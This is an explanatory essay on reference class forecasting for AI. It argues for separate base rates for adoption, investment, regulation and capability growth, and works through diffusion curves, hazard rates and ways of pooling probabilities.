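# Separate reference classes for AI adoption, investment, regulation and capability growth

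## Base rates, reference classes and why forecasters split AI into parts

Reference class forecasting starts from the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the case at hand. Those past cases are the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them, or how its size or timing was distributed. Planners use the method to budget for railways and roads. People have argued since at least 2005 over whether it can be applied to artificial intelligence.

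Most of that argument is about whether AI as a whole resembles electricity, farming or nothing that has happened before. Some forecasters avoid this question by dividing the forecast into four components and looking for separate precedents for each: adoption (how many people and firms use AI, and how much), investment (what companies spend on chips, buildings and power supply), regulation (which laws and treaties governments agree on, and when) and capability growth (how quickly AI systems get better at tasks).

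### The inside view and the outside view

The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency, they distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author's name are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

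A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But if there are ten possible mishaps, independent of one another and each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong. Forecasters now call this the outside view, and call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

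*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman saw the difference on a committee writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The committee carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert's own guess, made before anyone asked about the other teams, had been optimistic even though the expert already knew how they had fared.

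Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who brought reference class forecasting into public budgeting, reduces it to three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. They then estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally place the new case in that distribution.

The third step lets some inside knowledge back in, and Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, give the arithmetic for it:

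forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation, between 0 and 1, between the forecaster's estimates and actual outcomes. In their example, a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, comparable railways cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6. The forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. A planner with no predictive skill (r = 0) should use the class average. For a new technology, hardly anyone has a record long enough to calculate r. A cautious forecaster will therefore choose a low value, which moves the forecast towards a class average that may be disputed.

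Reviewers first used the method in practice in 2004, to assess the budget for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated the cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. The reviewers compared the plan with 46 rail projects and concluded that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and that £400 million would reduce the risk of an overrun to 20%.

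AI is very different from trams, and the method's founders acknowledged its limits. Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also noted that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have little or no distributional data. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find when a technology is unfamiliar.

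Kahneman and Tversky suggested that forecasters who lack a suitable reference class can predict a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies seem incomparable in cost, but they can be compared by the percentage by which they exceeded their budgets, because overruns depend on how realistically people plan, and people plan in much the same way everywhere. Splitting an AI forecast into components applies the same idea. There is no set of earlier AIs to compare with, but many firms have adopted new machines and many legislatures have faced new hazards.

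### One case belongs to many classes

To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, a forecaster could use the crash rate over the past ten years for all aircraft, for that model, or for that airline's fleet. The aircraft belongs to all of these classes, and their rates differ. Choosing which one to use is called the reference class problem. The rules of probability do not solve it, because they govern how to combine probabilities, not which frequency to start from. Always choosing the narrowest class does not solve it either, because a sufficiently full description fits only the one aircraft whose future the forecaster is trying to predict.

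Kahneman and Tversky had the same difficulty choosing a reference class to forecast a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels is large and has a well-known distribution, but the books in it vary widely. The same author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best class. That choice depends on a judgement about relevance, and two careful forecasters can follow the working rules for such judgements and still disagree.

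With a novel, the disagreement shifts a sales figure. With AI, the candidate classes lead to futures that have almost nothing in common.

### Reference class tennis

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one that favours its own conclusion. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a dispute with three sides. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had classed the expectation of an AI-driven transformation with prophecies of a new world, good or evil, and gave these a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson preferred the class of past jumps in growth. By Hanson's figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. He extrapolated that the next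 mode of growth would double the economy every week or two. Yudkowsky himself chose the class that contains the origin of life and the shift from evolutionary to human design, and concluded from it that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly conservative. He pointed out that, whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right precedent.

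Yudkowsky also objected to how people used the psychological research. Students who say they will finish an essay ten days early, but who finished their last one a day before the deadline, will probably finish this one a day before the deadline too. In that situation the forecaster has many earlier cases, and the new one resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another. He did not think that predicting homework well this way justified picking one historical comparison for AI and refusing further argument.

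Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded each side's abstractions are. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) argued in a mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that no past situation resembles AI closely enough. Hanson answered that the article they were discussing set no such condition. Both had a point. Planners learn from past rail projects even though those projects vary a good deal, but a handful of growth jumps since the first animal brains is very little data.

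The current debate is over whether to compare AI to electricity or to something like the arrival of a new species. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, started it in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to utopian and dystopian writers who treat it as akin to a separate species. By their account, electricity made no visible difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

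The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that electricity may well show that general-purpose technologies (those that spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions) take time to reshape the economy, but questions whether AI belongs in that class. Earlier tools helped people to act on the world with their minds, whereas AI emulates the mind, which in this writer's view places it among the rare technologies that "change what the species is". Defenders of the electricity comparison can point to the many earlier predictions of a complete break that failed. But taken to its limit, that reasoning would rule out any change larger than those already on record. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still called whether AI is normal the fundamental question 13 months after the Princeton essay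 appeared.

### The argument for splitting

The two sides of this exchange are largely talking about different quantities. The electricity precedent is about how long organisations take to change, while the species comparison is about what the systems can do. oliviahelens nearly says this, accepting the arguments about slow institutions and adding that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". On this view, the change could be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. A forecaster who accepts this can use electrification as a precedent for adoption and leave open what, if anything, is a precedent for capability growth.

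The basic argument for splitting AI into parts is that precedents can fail for one part and still hold for others. AI may have a feature with no precedent, such as the ability to help design its own successors. That would disqualify many precedents for capability growth, but not necessarily those for how long a hospital takes to change its procedures or a parliament takes to pass a law. A forecaster who uses a single class for all of AI has to either discard every precedent because of one anomaly or ignore the anomaly to keep the rest.

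In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the main published case for treating the parts separately. They distinguish invention (new AI methods, such as large language models), innovation (products and applications that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use them) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use spreads), and argue that each has its own speed limits. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the sequence slightly differently and gives each stage its own measure.

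| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The gap between being capable and being reliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

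Their strongest evidence concerns the gap between new methods and their use. In earlier work, they collected about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for instance by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex tools could fail in ways that tests had missed. The health-software company Epic built a sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not be known early enough for a prediction to be useful.

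Two examples in the same essay show the difference between the stages more clearly. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers had to expand the practice slowly.

One forecaster's record also gives a little evidence for splitting AI into parts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a detailed picture of AI up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) judge his technical predictions eerily accurate and his predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, but rating the whole forecast right or wrong would have hidden the difference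 between its technical and social predictions, which is the most useful thing about it.

The Princeton essay makes only part of this argument. Investment is not one of its stages, and regulation appears mainly as a brake on adoption. The essay says it does not try to quantify probabilities, and it compares AI with general-purpose technologies throughout. A forecaster who wants separate base rates for adoption, investment, regulation and capability growth has to find most of them elsewhere.

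Splitting AI into parts does not end reference class tennis either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the uptake of generative AI with that of the personal computer. oliviahelens rejects the comparison and proposes social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread over years rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the dispute is now narrower, and both sides are discussing rates of use, which surveys can measure.

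### The argument against: the parts drive one another

The argument against splitting is that the four components affect one another. Better systems attract customers, and the current and expected revenue from those customers attracts investment. Investment buys computing power, which is used to build better systems. Visible harm or lost jobs lead to regulation, which can slow the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop.

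Ordinary feedback poses little problem because past technologies had it too, so their base rates already include its effects. A greater problem arises if one component breaks with its precedents altogether. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that developers might soon build a system able to develop its own successor, and that the resulting self-improvement would transform the economy and the wider world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the leading laboratories would automate large parts of their research and engineering that year. It estimated that within a year or two, each laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

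If that happens, reference classes for more than capability growth may become less reliable. During the 40 years that factories took to profit from electricity, people experimented with layouts, management and training. The base rate for adoption therefore partly measures how fast human engineers and managers solve problems. A system that did much of a firm's problem-solving would loosen that constraint and make the precedent less relevant. The same applies to product development. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that general methods had come nowhere near replacing the hand-coding of applications. A year later oliviahelens considered this falsified, citing firms that write little code by hand and Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that had written about 90% of its own code.

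The links also affect how likely the four sets of precedents are to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 when one failure always spreads to the rest. The separate forecasts look the same in both cases, so a forecaster who combines them without considering the links will badly underestimate the chance of a future unlike any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that mixing parts of their view with parts of the one in *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent jumble. They write that if their own view is mistaken, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

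They reply that the important limits lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. Drug trials take time because patients' bodies take time to respond, and societies restrict experiments on people however good the software is. They say the argument holds no matter how fast methods improve. In a footnote to their later guide, though, they allow that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

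If AI capability outpaced its own precedents, the old base rates would still hold for some delays but not for others. A forecaster who splits AI into components therefore has to identify what made the earlier cases of each component slow or fast, and show that this cause would still operate. The time a regulator takes to approve a medical device passes this test fairly easily, because it depends on evidence from patients and on the agency's procedures. The time a company spends waiting for programmers to connect a new tool to its old databases does not pass if the tool can do the connecting. The base rate for that delay holds only if capability stays near its trend, and the forecaster should state that assumption alongside the number.

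Forecasters who split AI into parts still need to estimate how strongly and how quickly the parts affect each other. A break in the capability trend can change a forecast of next year's spending if investors respond within a quarter, but it hardly affects a five-year forecast of regulation if legislators would take ten years to respond.

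## Defining the four quantities and choosing a reference class for each

To find a base rate for each component, a forecaster has to decide exactly what to forecast, what kind of base rate to use and which past cases to take it from. Reference class tennis is a dispute over which past cases to use, but a loosely worded question can spoil a forecast before anyone has chosen a class.

### Questions that past records can answer

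A usable question specifies a unit, a place and a date, so that people who disagree about AI will still agree afterwards on the answer. The last question in the table relies on METR, an organisation that tests AI models and estimates their time horizons.

| Component | Vague question | Usable question |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Will businesses embrace AI? | What share of US employer businesses will tell the Census Bureau that they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, in its last survey of 2027? |
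| Investment | Is AI a bubble? | How many US dollars will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together report spending on property and equipment in calendar year 2027? |
| Regulation | Will governments rein AI in? | Will the United States enact a federal statute by 31 December 2028 that obliges developers of AI models to report safety incidents to a federal agency? |
| Capability growth | When will AI match people? | What will be METR's highest estimate of the 50% time horizon on software tasks for any model released by 31 December 2027? |

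The regulation question needs the most careful wording. The forecaster has to specify whether to count a statute that is not yet in force, an executive order, or a duty that covers only government contractors.

Some quantities can be defined precisely but have no historical counterpart, so a forecaster needs a related quantity that does. To forecast the dollar spending of four named companies, for example, a forecaster can find the base rate for investment as a share of national output, which can be compared with the nineteenth century, and convert it to dollars at the end. Time horizons have no counterpart before AI, but a forecaster can compare how long a steady rate of improvement lasted in different technologies before it sped up or stalled. Adoption is the easiest to compare, because people have long counted the users of new technologies.

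### What the public figures leave out

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a guide to the public data published by the US Federal Reserve in July 2026, covers three of the four quantities. It gives no series for regulation, so a forecaster has to build one from statute books and treaty records.

Soto and colleagues use METR's time horizons to measure capability. They note that AI models soon reached the top of earlier exam-based benchmarks, and a score capped at 100% is a poor basis for a long forecast. But METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, and a time horizon measures whether a model can do a task, not whether a firm would save money by using it. The savings also depend on what the firm spends on fitting the model into its own systems, which nobody observes directly, and on the price it pays to run the model. Soto and colleagues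 publish no series for those prices because most contracts are private.

None of the three main investment series isolates AI. Capital expenditure (capex) in company filings includes spending unrelated to AI and omits leased data centres, so a company that switched from building to leasing would seem to be cutting back. The Census Bureau's construction figures cover data centre buildings, but buildings account for less than half of a data centre's value, and equipment makes up most of the rest. The national accounts record spending on computers, including ordinary office machines. Economists can extend the trend from before 2023 and treat anything above it as AI spending, though this becomes less reliable over time as other changes affect the trend.

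The Census Bureau measures adoption with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau switched from asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. A forecast of 18% for that winter would have been right only because the wording changed.

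*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share under the broader question rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The programmer Simon Willison found that the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms now answer that they do not know.

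Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, also returned to a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025. The chart seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, with the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used it falling from about 14% to 12%. Under the new wording, that share rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Figures from the two wordings are not comparable, but the later rise is a reason not to treat a two-point dip as a turning point.

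Other surveys give very different levels. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A forecaster could therefore cite real data for a starting level of 25%, 41% or 69%. The forecasting question should include the survey's wording and specify what happens if it changes, for instance that the last result under the old wording will count. The historical figures also have to measure adoption in the same way. If an old record counts every factory with at least one electric motor, the comparable figure for AI is the share of firms with any use at all.

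### Frequencies, sizes, hazard rates and trends

The next step is to choose the kind of base rate. The simplest is a frequency, which is the share of past cases in which something happened. It suits yes-or-no questions with a fixed period and many similar past cases, such as whether a bill that has left committee will become law before the session ends.

Most questions about AI regulation have no such fixed period. Lawmakers may act next year or in 20 years, and for some past hazards they have still not acted. A hazard rate can use these unfinished cases. Suppose a forecaster finds ten earlier hazards and follows each from the first serious call for a law until a law passed or, if none did, until today. Six of them led to laws, and the ten waits add up to 120 years. The hazard rate is 6 ÷ 120, or 5% a year. The chance of a law within *n* years is then

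1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which gives 18.5% for four years and 40% for ten. The formula assumes the same chance every year. If laws tend to follow accidents, the forecaster needs one rate for ordinary years and another for the years after an accident.

Few people doubt that companies will spend money on AI next year, but it is uncertain how much they will spend, how long the boom will last and how far spending will fall afterwards. For investment, the useful record is therefore the distribution of peaks, durations and declines in earlier booms, because an average alone would hide how much those booms differed.

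For capability growth, the natural base rate is a trend, such as the doubling time of a performance measure. A trend from AI's own past is a single case, however many data points it includes. To judge how far to trust it, a forecaster needs a reference class of other trends that had been steady for about as long, and a count of how many continued.

Adoption follows a trend, but it can't exceed 100% of firms. This ceiling hardly matters over a short period. The Census figures rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. Extending that rise for another year gives 33% if the share keeps growing by the same number of points, 35% if it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of 100%, and 37% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. After five years, the same assumptions give 66%, 80% and an impossible 180%. A forecast for next year can therefore rely mostly on the survey's own trend,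 but a longer one depends on the shape of the curve, which can be learned only from technologies that have finished spreading. Those technologies also show how often adoption levelled off well below 100%.

### Drawing up the class

The third step is to choose the past cases. The forecaster should write down the rival classes, with a reason for each, before looking up how the cases turned out. This is hard with famous cases such as railway manias, which everyone already knows ended in crashes. A written rule for membership helps. If the class is "every technology whose household use the government began recording before it reached 5%", the forecaster has to include every technology in the records that qualifies, even those that do not fit the argument.

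Each reason should state a mechanism, the cause that the past cases share with AI. Luke Muehlhauser makes this the main test in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), where he argues that an outside view works best when the past cases have a causal structure similar to that of the new one. His example of a failure is the speed at which a computer chip carries out instructions one after another. This speed had risen for decades, through several changes of hardware, which suggested that it would keep rising. It stopped rising in about 2004 because engineers could not reduce the energy used per operation as fast as they raised the speed, so the chips produced too much heat.

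When readers asked Muehlhauser whether anyone had predicted this at the time, a researcher checking the question for him replied in the comments that the chip industry's own planning reports had identified the obstacles well in advance and dated them quite accurately. Yet the speed tables in the 2001 to 2005 editions were far too optimistic. The industry described those figures as targets, which may partly excuse the error. Even so, people can understand what will end a trend and still publish numbers that assume it will continue.

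Failures and forgotten cases belong in the class too. In the example of the ten hazards, suppose the four with no law account for 80 of the 120 years. A forecaster who started from a list of well-known laws would miss those four and estimate a hazard rate of 6 ÷ 40, or 15% a year. The estimated chance of a law within four years would then rise from 18.5% to 48%. Adoption has the same problem, because people mostly remember the technologies that spread.

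The forecaster can also check the estimate by dropping one case at a time and recalculating. Suppose five booms lasted 3, 4, 5, 6 and 17 years from start to peak. The average is 7 years, but it falls to 4.5 without the longest boom and rises to 8 without the shortest. The median is 5 and stays between 4.5 and 5.5 whichever boom is left out. If one case can move the average this far, the forecaster should use the median or a range, and should be ready to defend including the 17-year boom.

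### Testing classes against past data

With enough past cases, a forecaster can test reference classes instead of arguing about them. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) reports the most thorough test among the studies discussed here, using records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm in each year, they formed a class of firms from earlier years that had resembled it in one characteristic, such as size or profit margin. Every class had at least 20 cases and included only firms whose later growth was already known by the year of the forecast. The growth rates in the class became the forecast.

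The researchers then looked at where each firm's actual growth fell within its forecast. If a class is a good guide, 10% of firms should finish below the tenth percentile of their forecasts, half below the median, and so on. They ran this check for 336 combinations of characteristic, class size and number of past years, at each of four forecast lengths.

Analysts typically use a firm's industry as its reference class, but this gave the worst results for one-, three- and five-year forecasts. Classes based on sales, which Credit Suisse had published in 2015 without testing, were also clearly worse than the best. The best classes grouped firms whose operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) had changed by a similar amount over several years. For one-year forecasts, the best of these missed the correct percentiles by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Theising and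 colleagues suggest that margins reflect the strength of a firm's market position, but they offer this as an intuition to explain the result after they had found it.

They also compared analysts' forecasts with the best class. Forty-three analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by 14% to 23% the following year. The highest forecast was at about the 88th percentile, so only about one in ten comparable firms had grown that fast. The analysts could still have been right, but they needed good reasons to expect Amazon to do so much better than most of the class.

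The follow-up study *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) matched firms on several characteristics at once. It ranked the firms on each characteristic, added up the differences in rank from the firm in question and kept the closest. Condensing many characteristics into a few composite ones beforehand improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the length of the forecast. The study also tried requiring a close match on every characteristic separately, which can leave few firms or none. Requiring a precedent for AI to be general-purpose, made of software, cheap to copy and able to write its own code can likewise leave few candidates or none.

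Both studies build a separate reference class around each firm instead of sorting all firms into fixed groups. A firm near the edge of a fixed group may have less in common with most of that group than with its neighbours in the next one. "General-purpose technologies" is also a fixed group. Someone who doubts that AI belongs in it can still ask which past technologies are closest to AI in price, in ease of installation or in how much a firm must reorganise to use them.

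The tests only check whether the stated percentages are right on average. Percentages from a very broad class might pass and still be of little use for predicting any one firm's growth. Only 48% of the records had a matching record ten years later, so the ten-year results describe firms that survived. The method also assumes that the link between a characteristic and later growth stays much the same over time, which 70 years of data can support for sales growth but which is the main point in dispute for AI.

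Four or five infrastructure booms cannot support such a test, because they would not fill even one class of 20. They are also too few to separate a good rule from a lucky one. Suppose someone tries 336 rules for predicting whether a boom ended in a crash, each no better than a coin toss. Each rule has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about all five booms, so about ten of them will have a perfect record. Theising and colleagues could compare so many combinations because they tested each one on at least 100,000 forecasts. A set of five booms also has a 33% chance of containing no example of an outcome that occurs in one boom in five.

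With so few cases, a forecaster has to rely on the stated mechanism and on checking how the estimate changes when each case is dropped in turn, and should give a wide range. Sometimes a different unit of analysis provides more cases. There have been few economy-wide booms, but thousands of companies have sharply increased their capital spending, and a forecaster could use their records to count how often such increases continued for another three years. The forecaster would then have to argue that what holds for single companies also holds when the largest ones all spend at once.

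### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Some forecasters use the term “outside view” for reasoning that involves no past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), where he listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. They include extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class.

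His main complaint was that people were using the good reputation reference class forecasting had earned in studies to support methods the studies had never tested. He recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. He still approved of reference classes, and of analogies if people called them analogies, by which he meant comparisons with fewer cases and looser similarities. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky proposed a test: if the new case differs more from the old ones than they differ from one another, the forecaster is using an analogy. By that standard, much of what people call reference class forecasting for AI is analogy.

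One reviewer on the forum LessWrong replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", but nobody gives up those words. In this reviewer's experience, distinguishing inside from outside views had often led to better predictions, while the slogan about banning the term had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean, which Kokotajlo called very sensible while standing by the original advice to ban the term. Another reviewer kept using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Both sides want forecasters to be specific, and the milder advice is enough for a forecast in four parts. A forecaster who writes "the outside view on investment is 30%" should add which class the figure comes from and how many cases are in it.

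### Using more than one class

The forecaster David Manheim thinks it is a mistake to search for a single correct reference class. His first example in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) is Tesla's share price, which was then $1,800. It had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but that range was no help in forecasting the price, and neither were other car makers or the few companies whose shares had risen ninefold in a year. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live, a forecaster could use the country's life expectancy for men (68), the ages at which Kim's brother, father and grandfather died (46, 70 and 82), or the lifespans of dictators. Kim may be the only member of the most relevant class, which might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler was killed after giving up a nuclear programme.

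Manheim concludes that every reference class comes from a model of how the world works. A demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes for Kim because they have different causes of death in mind. He expects a dozen researchers to produce at least a dozen classes for the effects of AI. Since nobody can know in advance which model is right, he recommends consulting several, as good forecasters do.

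Readers complained that this did not tell them how to choose or weight the classes, and one offered $100 for a solution. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a good model matters more. For share prices, the useful model is a random walk, in which the next movement does not depend on the last. The forecaster then needs a base rate for how much the price moves, not its level, and the choice of reference class matters much less. When Manheim forecast asset prices in a tournament, he used the range implied by the options market and scored far better than forecasters who had built their own models.

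Muehlhauser had made a similar recommendation in 2013. He proposed combining several classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting the result for anything known about the particular case. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

Using several reference classes helps, but less so when they share cases. Three classes of infrastructure boom that all include the railways and the 1990s telecoms boom amount to little more than one class. A forecaster should list the cases in each class side by side before treating agreement between the classes as extra evidence.

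### Pooling two base rates

Suppose one class of earlier laws gives a 5% chance that a certain AI law will pass within four years, and another class gives 40%. The forecaster trusts both equally and needs a single number. There are two common ways to pool them. The first is to average the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights the result is 22.5%.

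The second is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and one of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Their average is −1.67, which converts back to about 16%. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to estimates close to 0% or 100%.

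| Weight on the 5% class | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 33% | 29% |

In this example the choice of weights makes more difference than the choice of formula.

Averaging the probabilities is right when one of the classes is a good guide and the forecaster does not know which. There is then a 50% chance that the true figure is 5% and a 50% chance that it is 40%, which makes 22.5% overall. Alex Mennen argues for this method in *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) and shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In his example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A forecaster who used log-odds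 for no law, a weak law and a strong law would have to rescale the results to make them add up.

The case for averaging log-odds is strongest when several people forecast the same event and some know more than others. One reader of Mennen's post simulated experts who each looked at the same developing situation at a different, random moment. Those who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, so averaging log-odds, which gives extreme estimates more weight, did better. That reader and another also pointed out that averaging log-odds had beaten averaging probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Mennen objects that an extreme estimate may come from an unreliable source, which can then shift the result by any amount.

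Neither average is right if the two estimates rest on independent evidence. Suppose two experts each start by giving an event a 50% probability, then find separate evidence against it and move to 25%. The combined probability is 10%, lower than both estimates, because together they have more evidence than either has alone. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. Estimates from different reference classes are rarely independent in this way, because the classes are different readings of the same history.

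Rival reference classes are usually most like Mennen's case, because each rests on a different account of what drives the outcome. Averaging the probabilities is therefore the better default for them, while averaging log-odds suits pooling several people's forecasts. Log-odds also cause a problem when a class is small and the event has never happened in it. If the forecaster enters 0%, the log-odds are negative infinity and the pooled probability is zero, whatever the rates in the other classes. Estimating a rate from a class with no successes requires a separate method.

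For a quantity such as capex, the forecaster can pool the two reference classes' probabilities of exceeding each of several amounts. If one class points to a crash and the other to continued growth, the pooled distribution will have two peaks, and its mean will be an amount that neither class makes likely.

The forecaster should publish the separate figures along with the pooled one, because later evidence may favour one of the classes. Suppose the two classes start with equal weights, and lawmakers then do something that is four times as likely if the 40% class is the right one. The weight on that class rises from 50% to 80%, and the forecast rises from 22.5% to 33%.

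## Forecasting adoption from the spread of earlier technologies

Adoption has the fullest historical record of the four components. For some technologies, economists have figures going back two centuries and covering more than a hundred countries. But "adoption" can mean that a technology has reached a country, that people have tried it, that they use it for much of their work, or that they have reorganised their work around it. These stages can be decades apart, and much of the argument over precedents for AI comes from treating them as the same.

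### The diffusion curve and its ceiling

A diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have taken up a technology over time. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the standard method to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid maize across the American Midwest. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

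share in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint, m, is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The speed, r, is the continuous growth rate of the ratio between the number of users so far and the number still to come before the ceiling. A speed of 0.5 multiplies that ratio by about 1.65 every year.

Suppose the share of firms using a technology rises from 20% to 40% in two years along a logistic curve. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of current adopters to firms that have yet to adopt rises from 1:4 to 2:3. This gives a speed of about 0.49, and adoption takes about five more years to reach 90%. If the ceiling is 50%, the ratio of current adopters to remaining eventual adopters rises from 2:3 to 4:1. The speed is then about 0.90, and adoption reaches 45% within a year and hardly rises after that. Both curves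 fit the two observations exactly, and a survey halfway between them would not have helped much to distinguish the curves, because the first gives 29% for that year and the second gives 31%.

A forecaster therefore cannot tell from early figures how widely a technology will eventually be adopted. To estimate that, the forecaster can use the record of technologies that have finished spreading and knowledge of who could use the new one.

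### Electric motors in American factories

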